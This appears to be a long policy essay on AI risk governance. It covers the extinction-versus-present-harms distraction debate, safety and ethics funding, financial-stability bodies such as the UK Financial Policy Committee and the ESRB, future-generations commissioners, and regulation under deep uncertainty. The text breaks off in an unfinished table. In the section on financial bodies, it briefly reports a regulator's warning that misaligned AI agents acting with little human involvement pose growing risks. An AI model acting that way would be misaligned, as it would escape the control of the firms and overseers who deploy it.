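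In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to the claim that companies spread fear of extinction for profit in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Several employees have left AI companies to warn the public, some risking millions of dollars in shares. Alexander also shows that company leaders held these fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology.

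This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere warnings can still distract from present harms. A worried executive can prefer rules that hurt rivals more, and a journalist who covers an honest warning has less space for other stories. The idea that distant risks cost companies nothing has also become less convincing, because the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would delay a leading developer's next model and cost it money now.

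### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

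Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed different judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

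The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that large. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
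|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
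| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about 7% of the five-point scale in the first experiment. Concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they happened.

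One result does fit the distraction charge. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, though the effect narrowly missed significance at the 5% level after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this effect. Working back from the published figures, its results are compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 among the Americans it tested. The third experiment was not an exact replication, because the second also included Britons and had each person rate only one statement of each kind.

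*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates these results when it concludes that extinction headlines clearly raise concern about immediate harms, because only the first experiment's increase survived the correction. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding only that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

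### Ratings and real budgets

Someone rating risks can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose between them, as does an editor with one front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their article tests distraction only with ratings. They measured opinions after a single exposure to five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved.

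The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a similar distinction between individual opinions and the coalitions that lobby for policy. He once believed the distraction argument and now says he was wrong, according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He also doesn't think the coalitions have crowded each other out, and gives President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an early example of a policy that benefited both. The order came five months after the statement on extinction risk and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. In the same months, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

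Müller and Spielkamp offer evidence of influence on the other side. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows that safety funders had access to a senator, but not that he spent less time on discrimination as a result.

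The AI summits give mixed evidence. The narrow agenda at Bletchley left less room for discussing bias, but efforts to address present harms gained nothing when long-term risk disappeared from the New Delhi declaration.

Public attention to extinction and to present harms did not simply trade off in 2023 either. Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright were higher after that spring's burst of extinction coverage than before it. In a simple statistical model of searches for 14 related topics, greater interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright and AI ethics, but more in the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For the other ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model accounted for general interest in AI but not for other news, so it is weak evidence.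 *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation, so they may not hold the public's attention well enough to displace much else.

### Who pays for what

Funding for work on present harms did not fall when extinction became a prominent subject. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. It also raised its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute from about $330,000 to $550,000. The institute's founder, Timnit Gebru, is a leading critic of extinction warnings. Foundations may take more than a few months to change their priorities, but later commitments were even larger. Ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to work on democracy,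 education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the first grants from their shared fund came to $8 million in 2026, including $500,000 for Gebru's institute.

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster. Müller and Spielkamp criticised Open Philanthropy for directing $336 million to AI safety. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 13 funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion that year, a total that includes some double counting. By comparison, the ten foundations' pledge averages $100 million a year.

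This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out universities, governments and foundations that pay for research on bias through ordinary grants. Some of Coefficient's $1 billion may go to other catastrophic risks. But the gap is probably real, and it gives critics grounds to say that work on present harms gets too little money. It does not show that safety research took money from that work. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, might otherwise have spent the same sums on global health or animal welfare. There would be stronger evidence of distraction if a funder cut its support for work on bias to pay for work on extinction.

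### Two research communities and the work between them

Ethics and safety researchers mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Few papers directly reject the other field's approach, though ethics papers do so more often (1.5%) than safety papers (0.3%).

In Roytburg and Miller's network of co-authors, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but would lie on 52.9% even with random labels, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the network's shape rather than the divide. Roytburg and Miller chose not to count citations, so researchers may still learn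 from colleagues they never write with.

The divide matters for systems-level risk because each field covers only part of the subject. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, work on collusion among AI agents comes almost exclusively from safety researchers, while ethics researchers do more work on labour and the environment. Studying a danger that arises between agents, companies and workers requires both kinds of expertise. Yet of the 163 papers that engaged seriously with the other field, only six dealt with the idea that individually safe systems can be unsafe together, making it the rarest of the 15 themes identified.

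Funders could widen this gap without intending to. Suppose a researcher wants to study how thousands of AI booking agents from rival companies might jam a country's freight ports. Coefficient's call for new safety organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risks, so she would have to argue that a jam could become a catastrophe. The foundations behind the $500 million pledge might ask which workers or communities the project would help. Each funder could turn her down for good reasons and assume that the project suited the other.

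Systems-level research has a few supporters, but no large funder on either side of the debate makes it a main purpose. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic, which has a budget of up to $100 million for 2026, supports research on cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of several interests. The first phase of Britain's systemic safety grants also paid for some systems-level research.

### A rule that serves both camps

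Some legal scholars reply that governments do not need to choose between the camps. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) argues that rules against present harms create offices and powers that legislators can later extend to new dangers. Fear of catastrophe, in turn, can win support for these rules from people who would not otherwise care about privacy or discrimination. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) observes that the two camps support many of the same proposals and that neither trusts technology companies to regulate themselves.

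An independent inspector with access to a model before release, for example, can check both whether it treats women's job applications worse than men's and whether it helps people make a biological weapon. Tokson and colleagues argue that the same red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can expose toxic answers, dangerous knowledge and unexpected behaviour in new situations.

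Sharing an inspection also saves effort. Suppose arranging secure access takes 30 days of specialist work and testing for each kind of harm takes another 10. Two separate inspections would take 80 days, while a joint one would take 50. The savings give both camps a reason to support the same law.

If the inspectors have only 40 days, they can test for just one kind of harm, and the two camps will again compete over which one. The dispute over the EU's compulsory list of risks was largely about that choice. A shared rule therefore helps both camps only if its budget and list of tests cover both kinds of harm. The rule must also be extended to cover systems-level risks, since neither test would show what happens when the model interacts with thousands of other agents.

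### A rule that forces a choice

Legislators cannot avoid the conflict over open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone run and alter the model. People who fear biological attacks would welcome a law against publishing the weights of the most capable models, because users can strip out a model's safeguards and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. People who fear the power of large companies would object, because universities, small firms and independent auditors would depend on a few developers for access.

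Tokson and colleagues consider it an advantage that rules against present harms might discourage open development, which is hard to regulate. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the opposite complaint in its subheading, that fear of superintelligence is making AI "less transparent and more consolidated". For Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the central disagreement is over how much centralised control of AI is justified. Some of the papers they reviewed support open models because a company that controls access can change its strategy and leave its users stranded.

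As a partial compromise, a developer can release a model in stages, or a law can apply only above a certain level of danger. These measures reduce the number of models in dispute, but the regulator must still allow or forbid publication of each remaining model.

The choice between downloadable models and rented access doesn't neatly separate present harms from future ones, because concentrated power can also last for generations. Both options carry systems-level risk. If 40 banks download the same model, nobody may know how many of them share its flaws. If they all rent it from one company, that company can count them and correct a flaw for everyone, but its failure could stop all 40 at once.

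## Public bodies that speak for whole systems or future people

Most regulators oversee one part of society, and voters can defend their own interests at elections. Nobody automatically speaks for the financial system as a whole or for people who have not been born. Some parliaments have tried to fix this by giving a public body *standing*, a formal place in decisions. Standing can be a mandate to speak, access to data or a power to make decision-makers respond. The bodies that oversee the British and EU financial systems have kept their standing and now issue warnings about AI. Bodies that represent future people have proved less durable. Israel closed its commission after five years, and Hungary demoted its commissioner after less than four.

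### Elections and discounting

A minister who spends money in 2027 to prevent a disaster in 2077 has to defend the cost at the next election. The benefit comes about ten elections later and goes mostly to people who are now too young to vote or not yet born. Even success brings little praise, because voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen. Elections also discourage action against nearer dangers. Easy credit pleases house buyers and builders while it lasts, so a government has a reason to let its successor deal with a lending boom.

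Discounting would work against distant risks even if officials ignored elections. At a constant 3.5% a year, a loss of £1 trillion in 50 years counts today as

£1 trillion / 1.035⁵⁰ ≈ £179 billion.

An official who follows this rule would reject a measure that costs £200 billion now, even if it were certain to prevent the loss. If the loss has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the official would spend at most about £18 billion to prevent it.

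The main argument for discounting is that money can grow. If a government invested £179 billion at 3.5%, it would have £1 trillion in 50 years. Spending more than £179 billion now to prevent a £1 trillion loss in 50 years would leave future people worse off than investing the money and giving them the proceeds. They will probably also be richer than people today, so an extra pound would matter less to them.

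The main argument against discounting is that a harm matters just as much when its victim lives later. A discount rate mixes this moral question with a forecast of economic growth. If 2 percentage points of the 3.5% reflect expected growth, and the other 1.5 give later years less weight simply because they are later, the present value of the same £1 trillion loss depends heavily on which parts one accepts.

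| What the rate includes | Rate | Value today of £1 trillion lost in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and less weight for later years | 3.5% | £179 billion |
| Growth only | 2% | £372 billion |
| Less weight for later years only | 1.5% | £475 billion |
| Neither | 0% | £1 trillion |

The investment argument is strong for losses that leave the economy growing, such as storm damage to roads. It is much weaker for a disaster that stops growth, since later generations would not be richer and the investment might earn nothing. It also assumes that the government will set the money aside and that money can make up for the harm, but no fund could restore the political influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people may lose for good.

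For systems-level risks that may arrive soon, divided responsibility is a bigger obstacle than discounting. At a 3.5% annual discount rate, a market crash two years away keeps 93% of its weight, so discounting cannot explain why governments would neglect it. Each official is responsible for only one part of the system, and the remedy has been to give someone responsibility for all of it.

### Britain's Financial Policy Committee

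After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England for macroprudential regulation, or oversight of the whole financial system. The *Financial Services Act 2012* requires the committee to identify, monitor and reduce risks to the stability of the UK financial system, including those from connections between financial institutions. The committee therefore has a legal duty to look for dangers that an inspector of single firms would miss. However, it may not take steps that it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's capacity to support economic growth.

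The committee has 12 voting members, according to Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. Six are Bank executives, including the Governor, five come from outside, and one is the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms and markets behave. Several members also sit on the committees that supervise banks and payment systems, and can pass on what supervisors have learned. If the committee still lacks information, it can recommend that the Treasury require more companies to supply it.

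Its powers depend on whom it addresses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which appears in the table, checks the soundness of banks and insurers.

| Instrument | Addressed to | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Anyone | Nothing |
| Recommendation | The Treasury, the pensions regulator and others | Nothing |
| "Comply or explain" recommendation | PRA and FCA | Follow it, or give written reasons for not doing so |
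| Direction | PRA and FCA | Carry it out as soon as reasonably practicable |

The committee can give directions only for tools that the Treasury has prescribed and Parliament has approved, and it cannot target a single firm. By 2024 the approved tools covered extra capital for particular kinds of lending, limits on banks' total borrowing, and limits on mortgages. The committee also sets a buffer of capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones.

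In June 2014 the committee used its softer power to recommend that the PRA and the FCA limit loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more to 15% of a lender's new mortgages. For someone earning £40,000, that meant a loan of £180,000 or more. The danger was that too many heavily indebted households would cut their spending at the same time in a downturn, even though any one of the loans might have been safe. A minister facing an election might have hesitated to tell house buyers that they could borrow less, but the PRA made rules to carry out the recommendation and the FCA issued guidance.

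The committee had less control over pension funds, where it could only give advice. In September 2022, UK government bond prices fell sharply. Funds that pension schemes used to hold bonds with borrowed money had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The committee recommended that the Bank step in to steady the market and that the Pensions Regulator make the funds more resilient. In March 2023 it recommended that the regulator have a continuing remit to consider financial stability. The regulator had no legal duty to reply, and the committee's recommendations on the funds came after the crisis had begun.

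The committee made 24 recommendations between 2013 and September 2024. Bennett and colleagues, writing for the Bank itself, credit the committee with helping the financial system withstand Brexit, the pandemic and the rise in interest rates after 2021. Its contribution is hard to isolate because other reforms made after 2008 also strengthened banks.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has a similar task for the whole EU but weaker powers. It can issue warnings and recommend remedies to national governments, supervisors or the European Commission. Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* states that the board has no binding powers over its member institutions. Its recommendations come with an "act or explain" procedure, which the ESRB's *Recommendations* describes as a way to monitor compliance. The board decides case by case whether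 to publish a recommendation, partly because publicity can encourage the recipient to follow it. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), has an article on collecting and exchanging information.

Advice alone has sometimes led authorities to act. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended that European supervisors prepare a joint response to large cross-border cyber incidents, and they set up a framework through which financial authorities now share information and coordinate. The recommendation was easy to accept because it cost banks little and helped the supervisors who had to carry it out. One that cut a country's mortgage lending in the year before an election would be harder to accept.

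### What the financial bodies have done about AI

Both bodies have given AI a good deal of attention. In October 2026, the Bank and the FCA published a survey on AI agents in financial firms, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

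In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee considered how AI agents that respond to similar information might move deposits and investments quickly, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. Business Quarter reports that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee thought the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained authority. The Bank is also studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Their Project Logos puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in simulated markets.

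The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, discusses advanced AI mostly in terms of cyberattacks and shared suppliers. The committee warned that attackers could exploit a weakness common to many firms, and that misaligned agents become a greater risk as they take on complex tasks with little human involvement. Since July, the Bank has run a forum where large financial firms with access to the most advanced models can compare their experience. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report more about the suppliers they depend on, so that regulators can see where many firms rely on the same one.

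Those reports might still miss 40 banks that had all downloaded the same open model, because no company would be supplying it as a service. Britain also has a regime for overseeing "critical third parties", suppliers such as cloud companies whose failure could disrupt much of the financial system. The committee accepted that this regime would "only partially address" some of the risks from advanced AI.

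By 2024, Parliament had not approved any directions designed for AI. The committee could order tighter mortgage limits but had no comparable tool to limit how many banks relied on one model or to slow down trading agents. It could still make comply-or-explain recommendations on these subjects to the PRA and the FCA, or ask the Treasury for a new tool.

The ESRB's language was stronger than the legal instrument it used. In June 2026 it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) gives the reasons. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack, and the most advanced models can now do it in minutes or hours. These models are also likely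 to find many more flaws. Banks normally test each software fix before they install it. If too many urgent fixes arrive together, a bank must either leave some flaws open or install fixes it has barely tested, which could cause outages.

One bank can manage that choice badly without much harm to others, but because banks use the same operating systems and suppliers, many would face it in the same week. The ESRB concluded that defensive efforts by individual institutions would not be enough. It also worried that the leading AI developers are outside the EU, and asked for measures to give European institutions fair and timely access to new models.

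The three EU authorities that write detailed rules for banks, markets and insurers took up the subject within weeks. Their joint statement built on the ESRB's warning, a European Commission plan and a letter from the European Central Bank, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The ESRB had issued a general warning, so "act or explain", which applies to its recommendations, did not cover it. Before the ESRB published anything, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks directly, had already sent them its letter telling them to produce action plans by 31 October.

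The complaint that policy neglects systems-level risk doesn't apply to finance, where officials have a legal duty to look for such risks and applied it to AI within a few years of the technology's arrival. Outside finance, no equivalent body would notice a systems-level failure such as AI agents from rival companies jamming a country's ports.

### Guardians of future people in Wales and Finland

Wales has the best-known institution for future people. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 gives public bodies, including the Welsh Government, a duty to pursue long-term well-being. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh parliament, explains that these bodies must follow "five ways of working" and that the Auditor General and the Future Generations Commissioner oversee them. The commissioner can review a public body's work and make recommendations,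 but can't veto its decisions. The body must follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, so the system resembles "comply or explain".

The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, tested these powers on the Welsh Government's plan to build 14 miles of new motorway around Newport to relieve the M4, at a cost of £1.1 billion. Howe argued in *Commissioner challenges 1bn M4 road* that the plan did not seem likely to improve the lives of future generations, and that the money could do more good elsewhere. The government told a public inquiry that her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*).

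In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, who had since become First Minister, rejected the road. Howe welcomed the decision (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019), but the road was also expensive and unpopular with environmental groups, so its rejection is not clear evidence that the Act worked. The government had also not accepted her interpretation of the law. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported that she had arranged a meeting with officials to discuss "fundamental differences" in how they interpreted it. Howe probably made the road harder to defend, and an adviser can expect to do little more than that.

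In August 2023 the researcher von Knebel compared institutions for future generations across countries on power, impartiality and longevity, and judged that the Welsh commissioner worked best. Rewarding longevity is reasonable, since a body cannot protect future people once it has been abolished, but it also favours a body that avoids conflicts it might lose.

The Welsh Act can affect AI only indirectly. A council that wanted to use a model to decide who receives social care would have to consider the long-term effects, but a company that builds such models has no duties under the Act.

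Finland gave the task to members of parliament instead, through its parliament's Committee for the Future. In each electoral period the government sends parliament a report on society's long-term choices, and the committee leads parliament's response. It cannot delay or block a law. In 2021 it gave its opinion on a foresight report by the European Commission, after asking experts about the strengths and weaknesses of that report and of Finland's own methods. The committee's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) gives particular attention to who has the power to define the future.

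In 2021 the committee was already asking experts how AI could help with forecasting. In 2026 it published *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), its first AI-assisted survey of radical technologies. The survey sorts 100 technologies that may emerge by 2045 into 12 groups and considers their effects on society. This gives Finland's parliament a longer view than most parliaments have. The survey's influence on any particular decision is hard to trace, because legislators may use an idea years after reading about it, or never act on it.

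### Why Israel and Hungary weakened their guardians

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The Speaker appointed its head, the judge Shlomo Shoham, after a special parliamentary committee chose him. The commission could initiate bills and had authority over subjects including the environment, natural resources and science, according to the World Future Council's *Knesset Paper* (2016). It was also entitled to reasonable time to study a bill before giving its opinion.

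That right could amount to more than advice. If a budget had to pass by 31 December and the commission asked on 15 December for three weeks to examine it, the finance minister would have to miss the deadline or offer the commission something to finish sooner. The same request in March would cause the minister almost no difficulty. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* records an argument by the World Future Council, which campaigns for such institutions, that the commission had an informal veto over law-making.

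The commission shut down in 2006, after a single term. Its power to interrupt legislators had made it effective, but had also given them a reason to get rid of it. The researcher Teschner, quoted by FDSD, a British charity that studies democracy and sustainability, explains that members of the Knesset objected to the commission's cost and felt that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that it had failed to separate giving facts from making moral judgements, and was "depriving us of our role".

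Hungary's parliament voted to create the post of Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2007, after a campaign by the environmental group Védegylet with the president's support. It elected Sándor Fülöp in May 2008, and by December he had about 40 staff, according to a poster by the research project Converge. The abstract of *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* describes his powers as "strong and very specific".

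In January 2012 a new law merged Hungary's separate commissioners into one office for fundamental rights, and Fülöp became a deputy with more limited powers. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office* records that he resigned on 29 August, effective three days later. The ombudsman's *The Role of the Ombudsman* (AJBH) connects his departure to the merger. Many European countries have a single ombudsman, which can be cheaper and easier for the public to understand. The merger also fitted the government's wider efforts to centralise power, so Fülöp's demotion does not necessarily reflect how the government judged his work.

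Parliament still elects a deputy for future generations, and FDSD notes that the office can give opinions on draft laws that affect them. People can also petition the office when they believe a public body has infringed their rights, which may lead the Constitutional Court to review the law.

Neither office had much chance to deal with modern AI. Israel's office had technology in its remit, but it closed 16 years before ChatGPT appeared.

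### Advice, delay and binding power

| Body | Strongest formal power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Policy Committee | Binding directions to two regulators | Still operating |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Recommendations that recipients must act on or explain | Still operating |
| Welsh commissioner | Recommendations that public bodies need a good reason to reject | Still operating |
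| Finnish Committee for the Future | Reports and opinions | Still operating |
| Israeli commission | Time to study bills, which could delay them | Closed in 2006 |
| Hungarian commissioner | Its original "strong and very specific" powers | Reduced to a deputy in 2012 |

Broad powers seem to provoke more resistance than strong ones. The British committee has the strongest powers and has lasted, but its binding powers cover a short list of technical tools and apply to two regulators, not to ministers or members of parliament. The Israeli commission could interrupt legislators across much of their work. Six cases can't establish a rule, however, and Hungary's government also weakened other independent bodies.

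The British committee also benefits from how often financial systems fail. The crisis of 2008 was still recent when Parliament created the committee, and the bond-market crisis of 2022 gave a new reason to keep it. A guardian who warns about risks in 2075 may wait half a century for comparable evidence that the work is needed, and until then the office will look like an expense.

Delay is the least predictable of these powers. It can give officials time to notice an effect they have missed, which is useful if a decision would be hard to reverse. But delay matters more when a bill has a deadline, so a guardian may have great influence over a minor bill and none over an important one.

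Advice works best when the recipient already has a reason to listen, as the European supervisors did with cyber incidents. A duty to explain helps when the recipient would prefer to stay silent, because it makes a refusal public and gives journalists or opposition politicians a reason to ask about it. The recipient can still refuse, which matters because the guardian may be wrong.

### The democratic objection

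The Knesset member's complaint applies to more than one commission. Future people cannot choose a guardian, correct one who misrepresents them or remove one who fails, whereas voters can dismiss a minister whose forecasts or values they dislike. A guardian cannot ask future people what they will want, so has to guess, and the guess may resemble the guardian's own politics. Supporters of the Newport motorway could have said that future workers would need good transport links, while Howe could point to future people's need for a stable climate.

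Defenders can reply that elections also leave people out, because a parliament can make decisions that last for centuries and the people who will live with the results cannot vote. Democracies already let unelected judges protect minorities from majorities, and future people are even less able to protect themselves. This is a good reason to let someone speak for them but a weaker reason to let that person decide, because courts usually apply written rights, whereas "the needs of future generations" could bear on almost any law.

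The objection is weaker against the Financial Policy Committee, although its outside members are unelected and its decisions affect who can buy a house. Its task is narrower, and much of the disagreement about it is over facts, such as how many indebted households would stop spending in a recession. Elected politicians also supervise it closely. Parliament approves each binding tool, and the committee must publish its reasons, estimate costs and benefits where it can, and review every direction within a year.

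The Treasury, in turn, sends the committee recommendations every year, and the committee must follow them or explain in writing why it will not. In November 2024 the Chancellor asked it to look for ways finance could support growth, and it then studied how fast-growing companies raise money. Members of parliament also question the committee. When they criticised the authorities' approach to AI, the Bank replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

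A government that supervises a guardian can steer it towards growth, but can also steer it away from an unpopular warning, which brings back some of the short-termism the guardian was meant to correct. Finland's committee avoids the objection almost entirely because its members are elected, but they face the same electoral pressures as other members of parliament.

A constitution could protect a guardian from abolition by an ordinary majority. This would have helped the Israeli commission, but it would also make a bad guardian harder to remove, and Hungary reorganised its commissioners under a new constitution anyway. Wales has a more modest arrangement. Elected politicians keep the final decision, and public bodies must justify rejecting a recommendation, though a minister willing to publish a poor reason can still reject one.

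## Proposals for regulating AI under deep uncertainty

A public body with formal powers over AI still has to decide when to use them, often before anyone can estimate how likely a harm is. Uncertainty is *deep* when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on what might happen. Several researchers have proposed ways to regulate under these conditions, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed another in November 2026.

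### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but do not know which effects to prevent. By the time the effects are clear, jobs, buildings and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town council in 1905 could have banned cars from its centre but had little reason to. By 1975 the council knew about the fumes and deaths, but most of the town's shops and suburbs relied on cars.

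AI may leave less time between ignorance and dependence. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months. Over a two-year legislative process, they would therefore grow by a factor of

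2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, measured by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. If a parliament started drafting a law today and passed it in two years, and the trend held, models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a year and a half. Two years is fast for a major law, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

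The growth rate of METR's time horizons is fairly reliable. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. With a 10% error either way, the horizons would still grow by between 67 and 170 times in two years. The horizons are less certain than their growth rate, because a consistent error in the estimates of how long people take could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

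This does not mean that AI will do a hundred times as much harm. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Progress is also slower on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Equal multiples of task length can also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

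Harm also depends on who uses a model, what it is connected to and which safeguards surround it. The 2010 flash crash, for example, happened without an intelligent program. The calculation is therefore a better guide to long-term risks from more capable models than to systems-level risks, which can grow even if models become no more capable.

### Early action, adaptive institutions and lower thresholds

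Kolt and colleagues start from the same dilemma and propose three principles taken from fields that already deal with complex systems, such as public health and climate policy.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to act early and at scale. They draw an analogy to a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work best while few people have the virus, which is also when officials know least about it. Later the same measures achieve less, so the case for strong action can weaken even as the evidence improves. A flaw in a widely used trading tool might call for similar speed, and the regulator would have to reach every firm that used the tool. Human inspectors could not keep up, so Kolt and colleagues think regulators may need automated oversight despite its risks.

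Institutions should also adapt. Managers of fisheries and forests have long treated rules as provisional, revising them as they learned how the ecosystem responded. Kolt and colleagues examined four AI frameworks, two from the United States and one each from China and the EU. They found that all four could be revised, but found no statement of what information should prompt a revision. They see some advantage in leaving this open, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand. The danger is that rules may change without any new evidence about AI. President Trump revoked one of the four, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025 after an election.

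Their last principle, on how much evidence a regulator needs, is *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough choice when the best one is out of reach. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim test results without waiting for final ones. This resembles the precautionary principle, under which officials may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Critics object that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit test. Kolt and colleagues reply that precaution can pass this test if a harm spreads exponentially, because the damage from delay then multiplies while the losses from early action often only add up.

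Suppose a fault in a shared AI system may be causing losses of £1 million a week. Pausing the system would cost £5 million, and proving that the fault is real would take ten weeks.

| How losses grow | Loss after ten weeks | Pausing now pays if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
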